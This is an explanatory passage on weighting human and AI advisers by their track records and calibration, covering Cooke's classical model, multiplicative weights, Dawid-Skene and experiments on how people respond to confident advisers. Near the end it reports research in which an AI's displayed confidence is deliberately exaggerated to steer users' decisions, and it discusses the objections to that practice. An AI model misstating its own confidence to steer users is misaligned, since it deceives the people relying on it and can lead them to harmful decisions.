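In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested this trade-off on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave a probability for every answer option on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The researchers weighted each model by the probabilities it had given to the right answers on test questions, then used those weights to average the models' probabilities on new questions.

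With five test questions per subject, a single weight per model gave 86.5% accuracy and separate weights for each subject gave 85.9%. With 50 per subject, the separate weights did better, with 87.4% against 86.8%. These differences are small, but they are in the direction expected from sampling error. A combiner can avoid choosing between the two by shrinking a source's estimated accuracy in each subject towards its overall accuracy.

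Separate weights matter more when a source is bad at only one subject. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial advisers to a panel of three real models. In one version, the artificial advisers were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The panel got 67% of economics questions right with equal weights, 85% with a single weight per adviser, and 89% with separate weights.

A new version of a model raises the same problem. For example, a combiner who had learned to ignore Gemma 3 27B's confidence would have been wrong to ignore Gemma 4 31B's, which was much more informative.

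The old record is still useful as a prior. Suppose the old version was right on 160 of 200 answers and the new one is right on 12 of its first 20. Pooling the two records assumes that nothing has changed and gives an estimate of 78%. If the combiner counts the old record as only 20 answers' worth of evidence, the estimate is 70%.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-tested system for weighting human experts by their records is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and others developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease. Experts estimate unknown quantities rather than answer yes/no questions. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. Some of the questions are test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

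If an expert is calibrated, 5% of true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the p-value from a test of whether the observed shares fit this pattern:

- test statistic = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of test questions, s is the observed share in each range and p is the expected share. The p-value comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If two of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, one above and one below, and the rest split evenly, the expert scores 0.83. The score falls to 0.10 with four outside and 0.002 with six, if the values are again balanced.

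An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

In early results, the weighted forecast scored better than an equally weighted one in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same scoring formula and questions as the weighting did.

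Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights kept their advantage on questions not used to set them. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a question favours the experts who did badly on it. He split the questions in half instead, and performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. He gives the probability of at least 20 wins by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21 wins. The correct figure for 20 is 0.0047. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each of the 13 studies supplied two.

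Later tests set the weights using most of the questions and compared forecasts on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the count to 42 of 49 studies, with 530 experts in all. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. On the questions not used to set the weights, performance-weighted forecasts were slightly worse calibrated than equally weighted ones but considerably more informative.

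Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just luck. They created artificial experts by shuffling the real experts' answers to each question. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

This is good evidence that track records help on average, although it comes largely from the method's inventor and still uses the method's own score. It doesn't show that the weights in any one study are right. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight on at least one set, and seven of those eight got no weight on some sets and all of the weight on others.

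Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Bolger and Rowe's objection that the weights are uncertain. Equal weights avoid this problem, which may help explain why plain averages have done well in practice.

A source's track record is less informative when the test questions are related. An expert who didn't foresee a recession may miss the growth figures for ten countries because of that one mistake. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related questions in three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. At that rate, the earlier requirement of 126 answers per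 level would rise to about 200.

### Multiplicative weights

Computer scientists often use a simpler method, called multiplicative weights. Every source starts with the same weight, and after each question the combiner multiplies each source's weight by

- exp(−η × loss)

The loss measures how badly the source did on that question, and η controls how fast the weights change. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the sources' probabilities. If the loss is the squared error used in the Brier score and η is at most 0.5, the method has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes:

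- For squared error, exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. For the combined forecast, it is therefore at least the weighted average of its values for the sources.
- That average equals the total weight after the question divided by the total weight before it.
- Multiplying over all questions, exp(−η × combined forecast's total loss) is at least the final total weight divided by the number of sources N.
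- The final total weight is at least that of the best source, exp(−η × its total loss).
- The combined forecast's total loss is therefore at most the best source's total loss plus ln(N)/η.

With seven advisers and η = 0.5, the combined forecast's total loss exceeds that of the best source by at most 3.9, which is 0.08 per question over 50 questions and 0.004 over 1,000. This guarantee is based on the best source's probabilities as stated, so it doesn't account for any improvement that recalibration could achieve.

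The table shows each adviser's weight relative to A's after 50 questions, assuming losses match their expected values. It gives the weights first using stated confidence, then using perfectly recalibrated confidence.

| Adviser | Weight as stated | Weight after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.45 | 1 |
| E | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.17 | 0.17 |
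| G | 0.0004 | 0.57 |

Recalibration should come before scoring. The method rightly dismisses C, but it gives D less than half of A's weight for a fault that a two-row table would correct. It also gives G the same tiny weight as C because their Brier scores are equal, although G would get the same weight as E after recalibration.

Real weights will also differ from these by chance. If A and E make their errors independently, E will have a higher weight than A after 50 questions about 30% of the time. A low weight also persists when the source changes. Suppose a new version of C has a Brier score of 0.10, better than A's 0.1375. If it inherits C's weight, its weight will take about 420 questions to reach A's, so the combiner should reset the weight when the version changes.

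### Scoring before or after recalibration

In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) argue that experts should not be weighted by Brier score because it can reward bad calibration. They compare two forecasters who each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of days at each probability below 50% and on 99% of days at each probability above 50%.

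The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17 (the paper gives twice these values because it doubles the squared error). Nane and Cooke take this to show that a good score doesn't mean good quality. But a combiner who has the second forecaster's record can replace every forecast below 50% with 1% and every forecast above 50% with 99%, which lowers the score to 0.01. The second forecaster is Blackwell more informative than the first, since adding noise to its forecasts could reproduce the first's.

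The classical model would penalize the second forecaster heavily, because it scores experts' distributions without correcting them. The penalty also grows with the number of test questions, because the p-value of any miscalibrated expert eventually approaches zero, even if the miscalibration is tiny and a combiner could easily correct it.

Recalibration also adds error, because the combiner has to estimate the correction from limited data. For a source with two confidence levels as accurate as A's or D's, replacing the stated numbers with the observed share of correct answers at each level adds about 0.275/N to the expected Brier score, where N is the total number of answers. Correcting D removes 0.032, so the expected score improves overall after about nine answers. If D's confidence were wrong by only five percentage points at each level, the gain would be 0.0025 and the combiner would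 need about 110 answers. With fewer answers, they can shrink the corrected numbers towards the stated confidence. They should also score the recalibrated source on answers they didn't use to recalibrate it, or the score will overstate its performance.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each source's error rates when nobody learns the right answers, using the pattern of agreement between sources. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and estimates the error rates as if those answers were correct. It then uses these rates to calculate a new probability for each possible answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

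A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three sources answer yes/no questions independently, and each is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. Let d be twice a source's accuracy minus one, so that it is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect source. Two sources then agree on a share a of questions, where 2a − 1 = d₁ × d₂. With three sources there are three such equations, which give

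- d₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If the first source agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and those two agree with each other on 62%, then d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so d₁ = 0.8 and the first source is right 90% of the time. Swapping every source's accuracy and error rate would give the same agreement rates, so the combiner has to assume that most of the sources are better than chance. With only two sources, there is one equation for two unknowns, so the combiner can't tell from their disagreements alone which is better, as Elga argued.

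A team can also check whether a source's confidence is informative by measuring how often the source agrees with an independent colleague. If the colleague is right 80% of the time, A agrees on 77% of questions when it states 95% confidence and 59% when it states 65%, while B agrees on 68% at either level. Detecting A's gap at two standard errors takes about 52 answers per confidence level, compared with about 12 when the right answers are known.

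All of this fails if sources share errors. Suppose two AI systems are near-copies that always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while an independent human is right 80% of the time. Each AI agrees with the human on 56% of questions. The formula then gives each AI an accuracy of 100% and the human 56%. More questions wouldn't help, because the calculation counts the AIs' agreement as evidence that they are right. Zheng and Zhang make the same objection to methods that infer reliability from disagreement, since unreliable models can agree with each other. A few questions with known answers would expose the problem.

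### A source with no record

A combiner who knows nothing about a particular source can still estimate its accuracy from the records of similar sources on similar questions. The right weight for its answer is the log-odds of that estimate. The weight is 0.62 for the source described earlier, which was equally likely to be right 50% or 80% of the time. New sources that the combiner has no way to tell apart should get equal weights, reduced if they are likely to share errors.

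High confidence from an unknown source should count for something only if similar sources have been more accurate when more confident. Even then, there is a limit to how much it can count. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the source is a coin-flipper, and otherwise its confidence is calibrated. If either kind is equally likely to state 99.9%, the likelihood ratio of "yes, 99.9%" is

- (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 18.6

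A 95% answer from a calibrated source would carry about the same weight, and no stated confidence could raise the ratio above 19. The limit is even lower if coin-flippers are more likely than good sources to claim near-certainty, as C does.

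## What happens when a person does the weighing?

Most people who hear "yes, 99.9%" from an unfamiliar source form an impression of how much the source knows, based partly on its confidence, rather than work out a likelihood ratio. Psychologists have mostly studied this with human advisers, and their early experiments seemed to give conflicting results about whether overconfidence helps or hurts an adviser.

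### The overconfident financial adviser

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

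According to Wake Forest University's press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, and two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. The release came out three years before the paper, so the published figures may differ.

The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment its confidence led them to overestimate how many of its predictions were correct. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

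The preference could be harmless, because if the two advisers differ only in the way A and D do, a client who recalibrates both will find them equally useful. But a client who takes the extreme numbers at face value will accept some bets that lose money on average.

### Witnesses who make a mistake

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues studied how people react on learning that a confident source was wrong. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony had no error, but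 less credible when it did.

In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants believed the unconfident witness more.

A single error can justify this reversal. Suppose a juror thinks each witness is equally likely to be calibrated or to be guessing between two possibilities. One witness claims 95% confidence and the other 65%. Before any error, the juror should expect the confident witness to be right 72.5% of the time and the hesitant one 57.5%. A calibrated witness is rarely wrong at 95%, so one error multiplies the odds that the confident witness is guessing by ten. The same error by the hesitant witness multiplies those odds by only 1.4. The juror should now expect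 the confident witness to be right 54% of the time and the hesitant one 56%.

In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness they believed. The researchers argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they know nothing else about a source, but stop relying on it once they can see whether it was justified. Young children don't seem to make this adjustment. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six judged sources by their confidence and accuracy, but only adults marked down sources whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

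### When the record is free, missing or costly

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that overconfidence helped the financial adviser and hurt the witness because the witness's accuracy was easier to check. A single obvious error is easy to notice, while comparing two advisers' probabilities for a long list of stocks takes effort.

In their first study, 184 people estimated the weights of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. They spread their confidence over 14 ranges of ten pounds each, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers told participants the adviser had seen a full-body photograph. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and hesitant ones 30%. An adviser was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all of them, and participants learned the correct weight after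 each photograph.

Participants later rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5:

| | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong every time | 2.23 | 2.84 |

As with the witnesses, confidence made an adviser who was wrong look worse. Sah and colleagues use "well calibrated" for both the confident adviser who was right and the hesitant adviser who was wrong. This is a loose use of the term, because an adviser who claims to be 30% confident and is never right is still overconfident by 30 percentage points.

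Participants moved 84% of the way from their own first estimate to the adviser's when the adviser was accurate, and 54% when the adviser was inaccurate. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Moving about halfway towards the inaccurate advisers may have been reasonable, because they missed by only 20 to 40 pounds and someone whose own guess was further off could still have gained from the advice.

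The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied access to feedback. Some participants got it free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets on each photograph. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
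|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| Costs a ticket | 77% | 54% | – | – |

When feedback was free, people followed the more accurate advisers, and the advisers' confidence made no significant difference. Without feedback, people couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and they followed the more confident ones instead. When people had to give up a ticket to get feedback, confidence again made a significant difference to how far they moved toward the advice, and accuracy didn't.

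It is reasonable to follow confident advisers if they are usually more accurate. Even the hesitant advisers claimed to know something, since 30% is more than four times the chance of picking one of 14 ranges at random. But Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when people take their advice, whether or not it is good. A client who follows confident advice gives those advisers a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

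Participants were also less likely to check confident advisers: 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Saving the ticket instead of spending it on feedback makes sense for someone who already believes that confidence matches accuracy, but it means they never find out if that belief is wrong. People who bought no feedback moved 83% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 42% towards that of hesitant ones. Those who bought some moved about two-thirds of the way with both kinds of adviser, although they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

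Some people distrust very confident advisers even without knowing their track record. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems highly certain. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, in which students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Reflective thinking and need for cognition may be less similar than their names suggest.

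The same research found that advisers can seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence is lower. Someone who relied on this cue would prefer adviser B, whose confidence varies at random, to the equally useful adviser E, who always says 80%.

### Seeing an AI's calibrated confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with an AI whose stated confidence is accurate. The 94 participants used facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On each of 20 questions, they gave an answer and their own confidence, saw a prediction from a simple statistical model, and then gave a final answer. Fifty participants also saw the model's confidence.

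The researchers chose questions on which the model was well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 90% on the ten high-confidence predictions, nine of which were right, and 60% on the ten low-confidence predictions, six of which were right. If confidence is treated as only high or low, the AUROC is 0.70. Yet people who saw the model's confidence were no more accurate than those who didn't. Their final answers were wrong less often when the model was wrong, but more often when it was right.

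People did benefit from informative confidence in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, but they saw the correct answer after every trial, whereas the participants in this study never saw it.

Ma and colleagues suggest that displaying an AI's confidence often fails because people compare it with their own, which may be badly calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, novices classified blood cells, and a typical novice who reported 95% confidence should have reported about 70%. Suppose such a novice disagrees on a yes/no question with a calibrated AI that reports 80%, and their errors are independent. The AI's answer has a 63% chance of being correct and the novice's has a 37% chance, but the novice keeps their own answer because 95% is higher than 80%.

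### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

One way to get the novice to follow the AI is to display a confidence above 95%. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) presents a method for choosing how much to exaggerate.

The researchers first recorded how people respond to advice. Each of 246 people answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities from photographs, detecting sarcasm, or judging incomes from census data. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. People changed their answers only about half the time.

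The researchers then trained two small neural networks on these responses. One predicts whether a person will change their answer, and the other predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both use the person's first answer and confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age and sex.

Finally, they searched for the best way to change the displayed confidence, using a straight line in log-odds:

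- log-odds of displayed confidence = α × log-odds of original confidence + β

Platt scaling uses the same kind of line, but Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the α and β that their two networks predicted would lead people to the best final answers. Since neither number can be negative, the adjustment never changes the AI's recommendation. β sets the minimum confidence displayed, which is 73% when β is 1. The best β was large, so the display showed fairly high confidence even when the AI's own confidence was low.

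They tested the line on new participants in the United States, 50 for each task, who saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Overall, those who saw the exaggerated version improved more after advice and became more confident in the correct answers. The same line also worked for British participants. With exaggerated confidence, their final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The improvement in accuracy across both countries was significant (p = 0.009).

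The gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. In the researchers' simulations, exaggerating the AI's confidence added 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time and 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time. People were giving good advice too little weight, and the exaggeration pushed them towards it. If they had been giving bad advice too much weight, the AI would have needed to show less confidence.

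A designer using this method therefore has to know how accurate the users are, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how they react to each level of confidence the AI displays. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that an accurate model of user behaviour is essential and that their method isn't yet suitable for practical use.

### Learning from a cautious AI

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are when they later work without it. *As Confidence Aligns*, a 2025 study that Hegeman and colleagues cite, found that people's confidence in themselves shifted towards the AI's average confidence and that the shift persisted. Most participants were already overconfident, and their calibration got worse.

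Hegeman and colleagues tested whether the same tendency could improve calibration. They asked 300 novices to judge the probability that white blood cells were blasts. The novices first judged 100 cells, seeing the correct answer after each, and then another 100, seeing the AI's prediction after each. In the final test, they had no AI and no feedback, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

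The AI was the overcautious classifier described earlier, and the researchers told participants that it was right about 94% of the time. A third of the participants saw its original probabilities, another third saw the more extreme recalibrated ones, and the rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Of the three groups, only the participants who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average reliability term in their Brier scores fell from 0.063 to 0.041. When a typical participant in this group said 95%, they should now have said about 83%, compared with 70% before, so they were still overconfident, but much less so.

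The participants didn't learn which cells to be more confident about. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group, and discrimination improved no more in the cautious group than in the others. Hegeman and colleagues also recalibrated everyone's judgments from before and after training to remove any general shift towards caution. A slight gain remained, about the same size in all three groups. This comparison was exploratory and had no significance test, but it agrees with the other measures. A combiner who already used a record of each novice's judgments to recalibrate them would have gained little from the training.

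The final test took place in the same session, so the effect could also be short-lived. The study covered one task and one AI, and its participants were novices who began overconfident. The same cautious display could make an underconfident person's calibration worse.

### The case against adjusted displays

Both experiments improved human judgment by showing people numbers that misstated the AI's reliability, but in opposite directions. Vodrahalli and colleagues improved the decisions people made with the AI's help by raising its confidence. Hegeman and colleagues found that confidence below the AI's accuracy helped people judge better without it, so a designer couldn't get both benefits from one number.

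An adjustment that helps one user can hurt another. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on certain questions, and the display shows either 80% or an exaggerated 96%. One user says 95% when they are right 70% of the time, like the novice above. The other says 90% and is right 90% of the time. When they disagree with the AI, both follow whichever number is higher. If errors are independent, their chances of ending up with the right answer are:

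| | AI shows 80% | AI shows 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident user | 37% | 63% |
| Calibrated user | 69% | 31% |

Exaggerating the AI's displayed confidence helps overconfident users but leads calibrated users to give up answers that were probably right. Vodrahalli and colleagues adjusted the displayed confidence in the same way for every participant, so some people could have done worse even when the average improved.

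The benefit of exaggeration may also fade. The participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers assumed that people's reactions to advice stay the same over time. Regular users might notice that answers shown with 96% confidence are often wrong. If they then react as the mock jurors did, they could come to trust the AI less than if it had shown 80% from the start.

Adjusting the AI's stated confidence also raises an ethical objection. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user. A doctor who sees 96% confidence may skip a test they would have ordered at 80%, and a colleague who reads the number later may not know that someone changed it. Hegeman and colleagues argue that designers should keep the calibrated probability available to users and openly label any adjusted number. They don't test whether a labelled adjustment would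 still work.

### Calibrating the person instead

In the table above, the overconfident user could also be right 63% of the time with the honest display if they learned to lower their 95% confidence to 70%. The calibrated user would lose nothing. Ma and colleagues looked for ways to teach people to correct their confidence, first without AI. They divided 241 people into four groups, all of which answered the same kind of income questions.

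- One group had to explain what might make their answer wrong before they stated their confidence.
- Another bet up to ten coins on each answer.
- A third first answered 20 extra questions. After each one they saw the correct answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident. At the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.
- The control group had no help.

Looking for reasons they might be wrong and getting feedback both lowered people's expected calibration error (ECE), while betting didn't. All three groups were more accurate than the control group, although the feedback group had also had more practice. The control group rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the two groups whose calibration had improved rated theirs.

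Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing people the correct answer after each question didn't improve their calibration. The feedback from Ma and colleagues may have worked because it included much more, such as the chart and a running record of confident mistakes.

The researchers then gave this feedback training to 57 people before they worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, and compared them with 60 untrained people. Trained participants agreed with the AI about as often as untrained ones. But when their first answer differed from the AI's, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence. This is the right rule for yes/no questions if the person and the AI are both calibrated and their errors are independent.

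Ma and colleagues also report that the trained participants rejected correct advice less often and performed better overall, but accepted wrong advice as often as before. Part of the improvement may again have come from the practice questions, since the untrained participants had only a few demonstrations. A stricter test would give both groups the same questions and correct answers, but tell only one group how its confidence compared with its accuracy.

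### A person or a formula?

The data Vodrahalli and colleagues used to train their networks allow a rough comparison between people and a very simple formula. The advice on each task was right about 80% of the time.

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% |

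The advice helped on every task, but people would have done even better by copying it every time. A regression fitted to both sets of answers might have beaten copying, because it could have used the person's answer when the AI was unsure. The dots experiment showed that people can weigh advice well after enough feedback, but the average human-AI team does worse than its better member.

A formula gives advisers with the same record the same weight, however impressive they sound. A system that uses one can also record outcomes for every adviser, including the confident ones that people don't bother to check. But without a record, the formula's weights are assumptions, which can be as bad as a person's impressions, as in the court cases that used the wrong base rate.

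A person can also notice things the formula has no input for, such as an absurd restaurant bill, a question unlike those in the record, or a document an AI has misread. But if people can overrule the formula whenever they feel sure, their overconfidence comes back into the decision. A team could count how often people were right when they overruled the formula, and allow overruling only in the kinds of cases where they were usually right.

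If a formula combines the person's answer with the AI's, the person should answer before seeing the AI's advice. Suppose a person who would have said "yes, 70%" hears an independent "yes, 80%" from the AI and correctly moves to 90%. If the formula then adds the AI's answer to the person's 90%, it counts the AI's answer twice and gives 97%. Answering first doesn't completely remove the AI's influence, because people's confidence can shift towards that of an AI they have worked with before. So the team would need to keep checking the person's calibration, as it does with a new version of the AI.
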